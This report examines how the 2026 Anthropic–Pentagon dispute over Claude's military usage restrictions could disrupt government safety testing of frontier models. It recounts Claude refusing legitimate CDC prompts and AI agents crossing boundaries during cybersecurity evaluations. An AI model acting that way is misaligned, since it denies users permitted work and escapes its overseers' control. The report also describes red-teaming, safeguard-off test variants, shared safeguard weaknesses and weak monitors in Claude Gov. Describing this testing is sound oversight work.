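# How government contract and military-use disputes affect the safety testing of frontier AI

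## How governments buy frontier models and how they test them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments both buy and test these models. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use them to analyse intelligence, plan operations and run simulations. Government specialists test them, often before public release, to find out whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

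Governments buy frontier models through contracts but test them mostly under voluntary agreements. Different offices handle buying and testing, but they deal with the same companies on behalf of the same government, so a contract dispute can affect testing. This risk became real in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) clashed over how the military may use Claude, Anthropic's model.

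### Buying: the contracts and their terms

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, but the government is free to spend far less. The contracts were for "agentic" systems, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, for use in combat, intelligence and office work. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules that agencies use to try out new technology quickly.

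Military staff were already using commercial models by then, through an Army workspace for language models and through data platforms such as the Maven Smart System.

AI developers usually need an intermediary to get a model onto a classified network. These networks have no link to the public internet, so a copy of the model has to run in computing facilities that the government has accredited for classified information, and few firms have them. In the partnership that Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the cloud, and Palantir, a data-analytics contractor, ran its platform on that cloud. Claude worked inside the platform, which passed analysts' questions to it. Palantir's environment was accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's tier for secret information. Anthropic (2026) claims to have been the first frontier developer on the government's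 classified networks.

Once the model is there, its developer can see very little. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the lawsuit that followed the Anthropic dispute. The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection: training that makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect and sometimes stop harmful activity as it happens, and a usage policy that customers agree to. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguards are much weaker. A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court called the usage policy "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot enforce it on the Pentagon by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon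 does with the model.

A usage restriction is a developer's rule on what a customer may do with its model, and it depends on the customer keeping a promise to follow it. Unlike a safeguard, it does not make the model refuse prompts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version, and safeguards built for the general public interfered with legitimate work until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

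Developers make exceptions to these rules for governments. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists the factors the company weighs before making one: the model's suitability for the job, the agency's legal authorities and willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. The public page gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example and keeps the bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. The Pentagon had looser terms. The court found that by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but that they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

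The Pentagon also wanted to remove those last restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) in which he called for "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his officials 180 days, until early July, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. This language allows the government to use a model for any legal purpose. Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the military applies to force in general.

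The government argues that elected officials and the law set the limits on military action, and that no supplier should have a veto over them. Anthropic made a narrower argument than its critics sometimes acknowledged, based on test results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's training and testing gave it no confidence that Claude was safe for the two excluded uses, and that it proposed the limits because it knew how these particular models fail. A usage restriction is one of the few ways a developer can use its own findings to limit what a military customer does with a model, and an any-lawful-use clause removes that option.

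In his strategy, Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, and made delivery of the newest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was referring to the military's own tests of whether a system is fit to field, which are separate from the tests for danger that other agencies run. But if the military wants every new model within a month, it is unlikely to wait long for either kind of test.

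### Testing: the two institutes and what they need

The American testing body, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. It is small, with a budget that the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

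On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, outlined the terms in a release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, work with the companies on how to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the British institute. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company that withheld a model would break its commitment but not the law.

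By May 2026 the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute. It has been building its evaluation team since November 2023 and has tested more than 30 advanced models, by its own count. In 2024 it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American partner, and the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. Testing in Britain is also voluntary. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that arrangement but declined to rule out legislation, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*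 (2026).

Government evaluators need much more than the model itself to test it before release. The fullest descriptions of what they need come from two accounts published on the same day in September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Testers need access to a model early, while the developer can still make changes, and they need versions with the safeguards off. If a model refuses a dangerous question, the tester learns that the refusal worked that time, but not whether the model could have answered. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both supplied "helpful-only" variants, which have certain guardrails removed. Anthropic provided a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could measure the model's capabilities separately from how well the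 protections limit them. OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have locked the testers out partway through.

Anthropic also gave the government testers details of how its safeguards fit together, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers, the smaller models that spot and block risky requests. This information would be very useful to an attacker, so sharing it depends on trusting whoever receives it.

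Testing also takes skilled people's time on both sides. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. The two met about once a week, and OpenAI built custom test configurations in response to what the testers found. Anthropic reported daily contact during critical phases. Finally, testing requires computing power. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

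By the companies' accounts, the effort was worthwhile. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and built an attack on them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Both companies had an interest in presenting themselves as good partners, but UK AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details.

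NIST's 2024 announcement mentions access and joint research, but not helpful-only versions, classifier scores, weekly meetings or a minimum number of weeks. Much of what made the testing good seems to have developed through practice and goodwill, so it could decline without anyone cancelling an agreement.

### Why some tests need classified knowledge

A company can hire outside experts to test a model for most dangers, but the facts that separate a harmless physics question from one that could help someone build a nuclear weapon are often secret. A developer without access to those facts cannot judge whether its model has revealed something important, and most of the people who know cannot lawfully tell it.

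Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Starting in April 2024, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude, meaning they attacked it to see what it would reveal. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

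After a year of this, the two sides built a classifier. According to Anthropic's account of the steps, the NNSA first drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company. Anthropic then turned the list into the classifier. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which confirmed whether the labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. Using artificial prompts allowed the two sides to run the test even though the NNSA could not release its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations.

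The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which leaves perhaps 80 harmless ones. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% could still raise none in 80 tries. In real traffic, where almost every conversation is innocent, that rate would produce far more false alarms than true detections. Anthropic did see some false alarms after it deployed the classifier in 2025. When there was news from the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events, and a second tool that reviews flagged conversations together had to clear them.

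Still, the company could not have built this without the NNSA, which supplied the knowledge and checked the answers. The NNSA is a federal agency and answers to the same president as the Pentagon.

### How a contract dispute could reach the testers

A contract dispute can disrupt safety testing most directly through a legal order. On 27 February 2026, after contract talks with Anthropic collapsed, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier might sabotage or subvert government systems, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against these measures in August, but they show how far such an order can reach. CAISI and the NNSA are federal agencies, so an order of this kind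 applies to them. It leaves open whether running a model to test it counts as "use", and a cautious agency lawyer may well decide that it does. The ban on contractors could also disrupt classified testing, which needs accredited computing facilities, because the firms that own them tend to be defence contractors.

Bargaining is harder to spot. Three days before the president's order, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened it with either the supply-chain designation or the Defense Production Act, a law that he said could compel the company to supply its model without restrictions. The court noticed the inconsistency in treating the company as both too dangerous to use and essential. Because testing is voluntary, it could become part of such negotiations. A company could slow its cooperation to gain leverage. Since the government has more power, a company in trouble would more plausibly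 offer extra testing to ease the dispute. A bad relationship would then increase testers' access, at least for a while.

The two sides can lose trust in each other even if neither makes a threat. The government's lawyers eventually argued that the Pentagon "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", citing the company's hostility in the press. An agency that believed this would have reason to doubt that the version it was testing matched the version on sale. A company, in turn, worries that the list of known weaknesses it gives to a testing centre could reach a department looking for grounds to punish it, which makes it safer to list fewer weaknesses.

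Losing staff is another risk, particularly for an office as small as CAISI. Evaluators who have spent a year learning one company's safeguards are hard to replace, and when a director leaves, the office loses that person's relationships. CAISI got a new director in April 2026, and the administration fired him within days.

The government can also move the testing elsewhere, such as to an intelligence agency or the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that staff at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such a move could bring the testers money, attention and better access to secrets. Critics told the Associated Press that it could also lead officials to soften or bury findings. For a company in dispute with the government, it matters a great deal whether the new host is a party to the dispute.

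### Separating an effect from a coincidence

A dispute and a change in testing can happen in the same month and have nothing to do with each other. Three questions establish what changed in a given case, before anyone argues about why:

1. Did access to models change? This covers which agencies received a model, how long before release, for how many weeks, and whether they got versions with the safeguards off.
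2. Did information sharing change? Companies pass on safeguard designs and reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Governments pass back findings and, as with the NNSA's indicators, carefully trimmed secrets. Publication counts here, and so does the exchange between Washington and London.
3. Did commitments change? These are the memoranda, the companies' published safety policies and their public pledges. A company can rewrite a policy and carry on testing exactly as before, or leave the policy alone and stop answering emails, so the documents are weak evidence about the practice.

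The cause is harder to establish, because 2026 offers several other explanations, above all the jump in what models can do in cyberattacks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) claims that the company's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but a government that even partly believed it would want earlier access to such models, examiners with experience of real cyber operations, and more secrecy about the results, even if it were on excellent terms with the company. One would expect the same changes if a contract dispute had pushed testing towards the security agencies, so such a shift alone cannot show which explanation is right.

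Other causes are more ordinary. A centre with $10 million a year may fall behind because it has too few people. The administration was already officially favouring speed over caution in January 2026, before the break with Anthropic, and that policy applied to every supplier. In the summer, AI agents crossed boundaries during several cybersecurity evaluations, which gave governments on both sides of the Atlantic a new reason to look at their testing rules.

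The best way to check whether a dispute changed safety testing is usually to compare the company involved with companies that had no such dispute. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements extending pre-release testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Pentagon was not trying to punish these firms, so concern about capabilities explains the agreements better than the Anthropic dispute does. A change that affected only Anthropic, soon after a step in the dispute, would suggest that the dispute was the cause. A document in which an official gives the dispute as the reason would be stronger evidence, though officials seldom write such things down. Britain is another useful comparison, because UK AISI tests many of the same models and the British government was not a party to the Pentagon's contracts.

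## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the contract dispute

The dispute grew out of talks that Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025 about deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon wants to offer commercial AI models to its three million military and civilian staff. Until then, the Pentagon had used Claude through contractors' platforms, under restrictions it had apparently never objected to. For the new deployment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

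### The negotiations

The demand was therefore older than the AI strategy of 9 January 2026, in which Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include any-lawful-use language. But the strategy made compromise harder. The Pentagon's negotiators could previously have granted one supplier an exception quietly, but an exception for Anthropic would now have contradicted the secretary's published policy, and every other supplier could have asked for the same.

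Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the strategy was one of three AI memoranda the Pentagon issued that day. Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January. In the strategy, he put the contract clause under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", alongside an instruction to avoid models with ideological "tuning". He seems to have regarded a supplier's restrictions as a kind of politics, while Anthropic presented them as engineering.

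Amodei negotiated for Anthropic with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, they debated the issues by email and exchanged drafts of contract language. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later testified that the talks stayed "cordial and amicable", and Michael did not dispute her account.

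Both sides were blunter in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. Michael told reporters that an AI company could not sell to the Department of War and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". In their emails, both men complained about the publicity. The Pentagon later listed Anthropic's statements to the press among its reasons for calling the company a security risk.

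Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on 24 February, the same day Anthropic issued a revised safety policy. By Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised such concerns and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, everyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He did not suggest at the meeting that Claude was insecure or that anyone had tampered with it.

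### What the two restrictions covered

Amodei (2026) set out the restrictions, "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* the day before the deadline. The Pentagon objected to any exceptions, so it never offered its own definition of either term. Hegseth said it "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose".

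The surveillance restriction barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and did not apply to foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Some mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, because the Fourth Amendment and the federal wiretap laws generally require a warrant or court order before the government searches an American's home or listens to their calls. An any-lawful-use clause would have kept those protections, so the restriction made a difference only where mass surveillance is legal.

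Amodei gave the example of using AI to combine detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and in the past an agency would have needed many analysts to combine them. With a capable model, it could automatically assemble them into a picture of any person's life, and do so for the whole population. Anthropic's terms would have barred the Pentagon from using Claude for this, while the Pentagon's terms would have allowed it unless another law prohibited it.

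The weapons restriction also applied only to using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He endorsed partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and the military was already using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations. Under the restriction, an officer could still have Claude sift intelligence about possible targets, as long as the officer decided whether to strike.

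Existing Pentagon policy does not ban weapons of that kind. Directive 3000.09, the department's standing rule on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some exceptions, senior officials must also approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive is a real check, but it is the department's own policy, so a secretary can rewrite it, whereas changing a contract term would have required both sides to agree. In his January strategy, Hegseth had already told his AI office to bring existing guidance on AI into line with the new approach.

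Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach of either restriction only from a leak, a whistleblower or the Pentagon itself.

### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth and Trump argued from democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces within legal limits set by Congress and the courts. If Anthropic could add its own limits, an unelected private company would hold some of the elected government's power over military operations, and it would answer to its owners for how it used that power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's refusal to let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

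This argument is strongest against the surveillance restriction. Amodei conceded that some of what he wanted to exclude is legal, and said that the law had not caught up. In a democracy, fixing an outdated law is normally the legislature's job, and a contractor who fixes it by contract bypasses that process. Anthropic could answer that refusing to sell a service is different from making law, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Not all elected officials agreed with Hegseth. In *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, Coons (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, called the two limits "commonsense policies" and said that the designation made Americans less safe.

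The Pentagon's second argument was that soldiers who plan around a tool need to know it will work when they are under attack. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. A crew defending a base against incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, which is too little time to make that call. The government's lawyers also repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. A similar refusal in combat could get people killed rather than just delay their work.

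The risk was smaller than Michael made it sound. The health agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, whereas the military had Claude Gov, on which the two restrictions were only contract terms. The court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. If a commander had broken the restriction in an emergency, the model would have kept working, and the contract dispute would have come afterwards.

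The worry about hesitation is harder to dismiss. Military lawyers take contracts seriously, and it is not always obvious what counts as "mass" surveillance or a "fully" autonomous weapon. An officer unsure whether an operation falls under either term might delay it or leave Claude out of the plan. Anthropic says it proposed contract language disclaiming any authority over operations. That language would have ruled out a company veto, but someone would still have had to decide what the two terms meant.

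### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. Language models make mistakes that their developers cannot fully predict, and the risk grows when a model acts for long stretches with little supervision. A person can catch these mistakes in most jobs, but by definition nobody checks a fully autonomous weapon's target before it fires. Amodei wrote that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" for this use and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons also need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist.

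He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. In theory, evidence could have settled this part of the dispute. The two sides could have agreed on a test, a required error rate and a date for review, but there is no sign that they did.

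Anthropic made two arguments for restricting surveillance. The first was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, so an analyst with a lawful purpose could end up breaking the law. Better models should make that less likely. The second argument was about rights. A more capable and reliable model can assemble more complete files on more people, so the case for the surveillance restriction gets stronger as models improve, while the case for the weapons restriction gets weaker. Testing could inform the case for the weapons restriction, but the case for the surveillance restriction depends on what Americans want their government to be able to do.

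Amodei also argued that the restrictions had not hindered the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts with it had never included the two uses, and to his knowledge neither exception had slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) claimed that the restrictions had not affected "a single government mission", and the Pentagon has not publicly named a mission that they affected. This helps Anthropic's case less than it seems to, because the Pentagon was worried about future missions with much better models. If the restrictions never affected a mission, Anthropic also gave up little by offering them in the past.

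The two sides disagreed about uses that neither said were happening. A buyer and a seller in that position can usually stop doing business, and Amodei had offered to do so. The Pentagon's two threats showed that it wanted a different outcome.

### Compelling a supplier and calling it a saboteur

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. Governments have normally used it to get goods faster. Hegseth proposed using it to get Claude without Anthropic's terms, arguing that the model was essential to national security. He never invoked it, so he never had to show that the law allowed this use.

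The supply-chain designation rests on the opposite claim. Congress passed the statute behind it, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system or secretly add unwanted functions to it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Nobody had applied the designation to an American company before.

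Compelling a supplier makes sense when the government trusts the product but the seller is unwilling to provide it. If the government thinks the seller may have sabotaged the product, it should want the product out of its systems. The conflict between compelling a seller and distrusting its product is worse with AI than with steel or ammunition. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one, so if it were forced to supply the military, it would keep delivering new models that the buyer could not fully inspect. If Michael was right that Anthropic might hide something in one of them, compulsion would have increased the danger.

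Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", and it is hard to disagree. They could be reconciled if the Pentagon needed Claude at once but had decided that it could not depend on an unwilling company for long. It might then force Anthropic to keep supplying the model for a while and exclude the company later. That worry about dependence is reasonable, and ordinary procurement rules let the Pentagon change suppliers because of it, but it does not make Anthropic a saboteur.

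The combination of threats is easier to understand as bargaining. Hegseth was telling Anthropic that if it refused, the government could either take the model anyway or damage the rest of the company's business. On 26 February Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand.

### The order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military and said the government would not do business with it again. Agencies "like the Department of War" would get six months to phase Claude out. He threatened to use the full power of the presidency against Anthropic if it did not help during that period, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

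A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

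Anthropic replied that it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the talks. It promised to sue, and told customers that Hegseth had no power to ban contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later agreed, saying at a hearing in March that the ban on contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When the judge asked why Hegseth had announced it, counsel answered, "I don't know." By then law firms were telling government contractors to check their exposure to Anthropic, and customers had paused or cancelled deals.

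The paperwork followed the announcement:

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Michael signs a four-page memorandum on the risk from Anthropic |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates the company |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives two letters, each citing a different statute |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Claude off all its systems within 180 days |

Michael's memorandum described a risk that had grown during the negotiations. He wrote that it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said Anthropic then used the talks for its own publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he wrote, its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations that their existing contract plainly allowed. He concluded that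 the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Some of these points look weaker on closer examination. The approval role turned out to be the real-time call about exceptions. The questioning was a remark by one unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation. The worry about black boxes is sound because nobody can fully inspect a frontier model, but it applies to every developer's models.

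On the morning of 4 March, two days after he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael was still trying to make a deal. He emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the Pentagon's designation letter that day. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's lawyers said in court that the designation came from Anthropic's attempt to limit military use of its models and had nothing to do with its public criticism. The judge disagreed, and in August she ruled the designation unlawful.

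The letters were much narrower in scope than the posts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He also apologised for the tone of an internal message in which he had accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about their agreement. He had written the message within hours of the president's order, and it was leaked the day before his apology.

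### The military keeps using Claude

Civilian agencies moved fastest. Within hours of Trump's post, the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for the government, announced it was suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security departments followed in early March. The General Services Administration also removed Anthropic from its Multiple Award Schedule, a list of pre-approved suppliers for agencies, according to Mondaq (2026).

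The Pentagon kept using Claude despite its complaint against Anthropic. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. This is second-hand, but it fits what Amodei wrote on 5 March, when he said the country was in the middle of major combat operations and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took.

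The continued use complied with the order, which allowed six months, but it counts against the stated reason for the designation. A military that believed its supplier might sabotage a system would take a large risk by using that system in a war, and an even larger one by accepting the supplier's engineers. The Pentagon may have had few alternatives on classified networks and judged that losing Claude was more dangerous than trusting Anthropic.

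### Safety work under the order

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned safety testing. Trump's ban on "all use" of Anthropic's technology made no exception for it, so agencies had to decide for themselves whether the ban applied to their testers. The formal designation, by contrast, relied on Section 3252, which covers Pentagon purchases for national security systems and gives Hegseth no power over the Commerce Department's testing centre or any other civilian agency.

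The order reached beyond ordinary purchases, most clearly at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear weapons questions. According to the court, in the first days of March the agency told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used an Anthropic model, and it sent "stop-work" orders to Anthropic. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, told the company that it was shutting Claude down.

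That instruction shows that the order halted joint work at the nuclear agency, the only agency with the secret knowledge needed to test for nuclear danger. It is unclear whether that work included red-teaming Claude for nuclear risks. The instruction's wording would cover such testing, but the agency and its laboratories also use AI models for ordinary research, and the court did not specify which projects stopped.

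Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March. This is even weaker evidence, because an office can take a chatbot off its staff's computers while evaluators elsewhere in the department keep testing unreleased models under a separate agreement.

The order put the Pentagon's own tests of Claude at risk more directly. Before each new Claude model went into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, but it responded to the findings. The tests existed because the Pentagon was buying Claude, so there would be no reason for them if it stopped. The military would then also stop sending Anthropic its findings on how the model behaved in military work, which was the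 subject of the argument over autonomous weapons.

The dispute led to one new examination of the model. In March, the Pentagon told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended changes. By the August ruling, its lawyers had not claimed that the audit found any.

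## Two courts on the supply-chain risk designation

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026 because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk twice, under different laws. The company received two letters on 4 March. One cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which deals with sabotage of national security systems. The other cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, described that law as rarely used.

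A company can contest a Section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court. Anthropic did so in San Francisco, where it also challenged the president's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Section 4713 determinations follow a separate route under the 2018 Act. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days after notice to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington. Anthropic used that petition to contest the Section 4713 determination (Anthropic, 2026).

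Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" its design, so under that law the Pentagon does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary.

### The California rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction that blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the president's post. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and move to other suppliers, as long as it followed the ordinary rules. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the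 D.C. Circuit had ruled.

Lin issued her final decision on 27 August without a trial. Both sides had agreed that she could decide on the written record, as Parloff noted in his live account of the hearing for Lawfare. She therefore based her technical findings on written declarations, without hearing experts cross-examined.

The judge ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, lack of notice, and the legality of the designation and of Hegseth's ban. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, which the company had supported with little more than passing references to statutes. Anthropic also claimed that individual agencies had cut ties without legal authority. That claim succeeded against the Pentagon and eight other agencies but failed against five that had not clearly made a final decision.

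Two of the departments in the case matter for safety testing. Lin ruled against the Energy Department, whose nuclear security agency had sent Anthropic the stop-work orders. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, won on the agency claim because the record did not show that its decision was final. Her findings on retaliation and notice applied to both departments, but she did not require either to resume work with Anthropic.

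**Retaliation.** The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms quietly. Lin did not believe it. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during that time, after 18 months of vetting. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's public statements.

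The government's lawyers also weakened their own case. They wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Signing the contract would not have removed that risk, yet Hegseth had told the company on 24 February that it could avoid designation by accepting his terms. At oral argument, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

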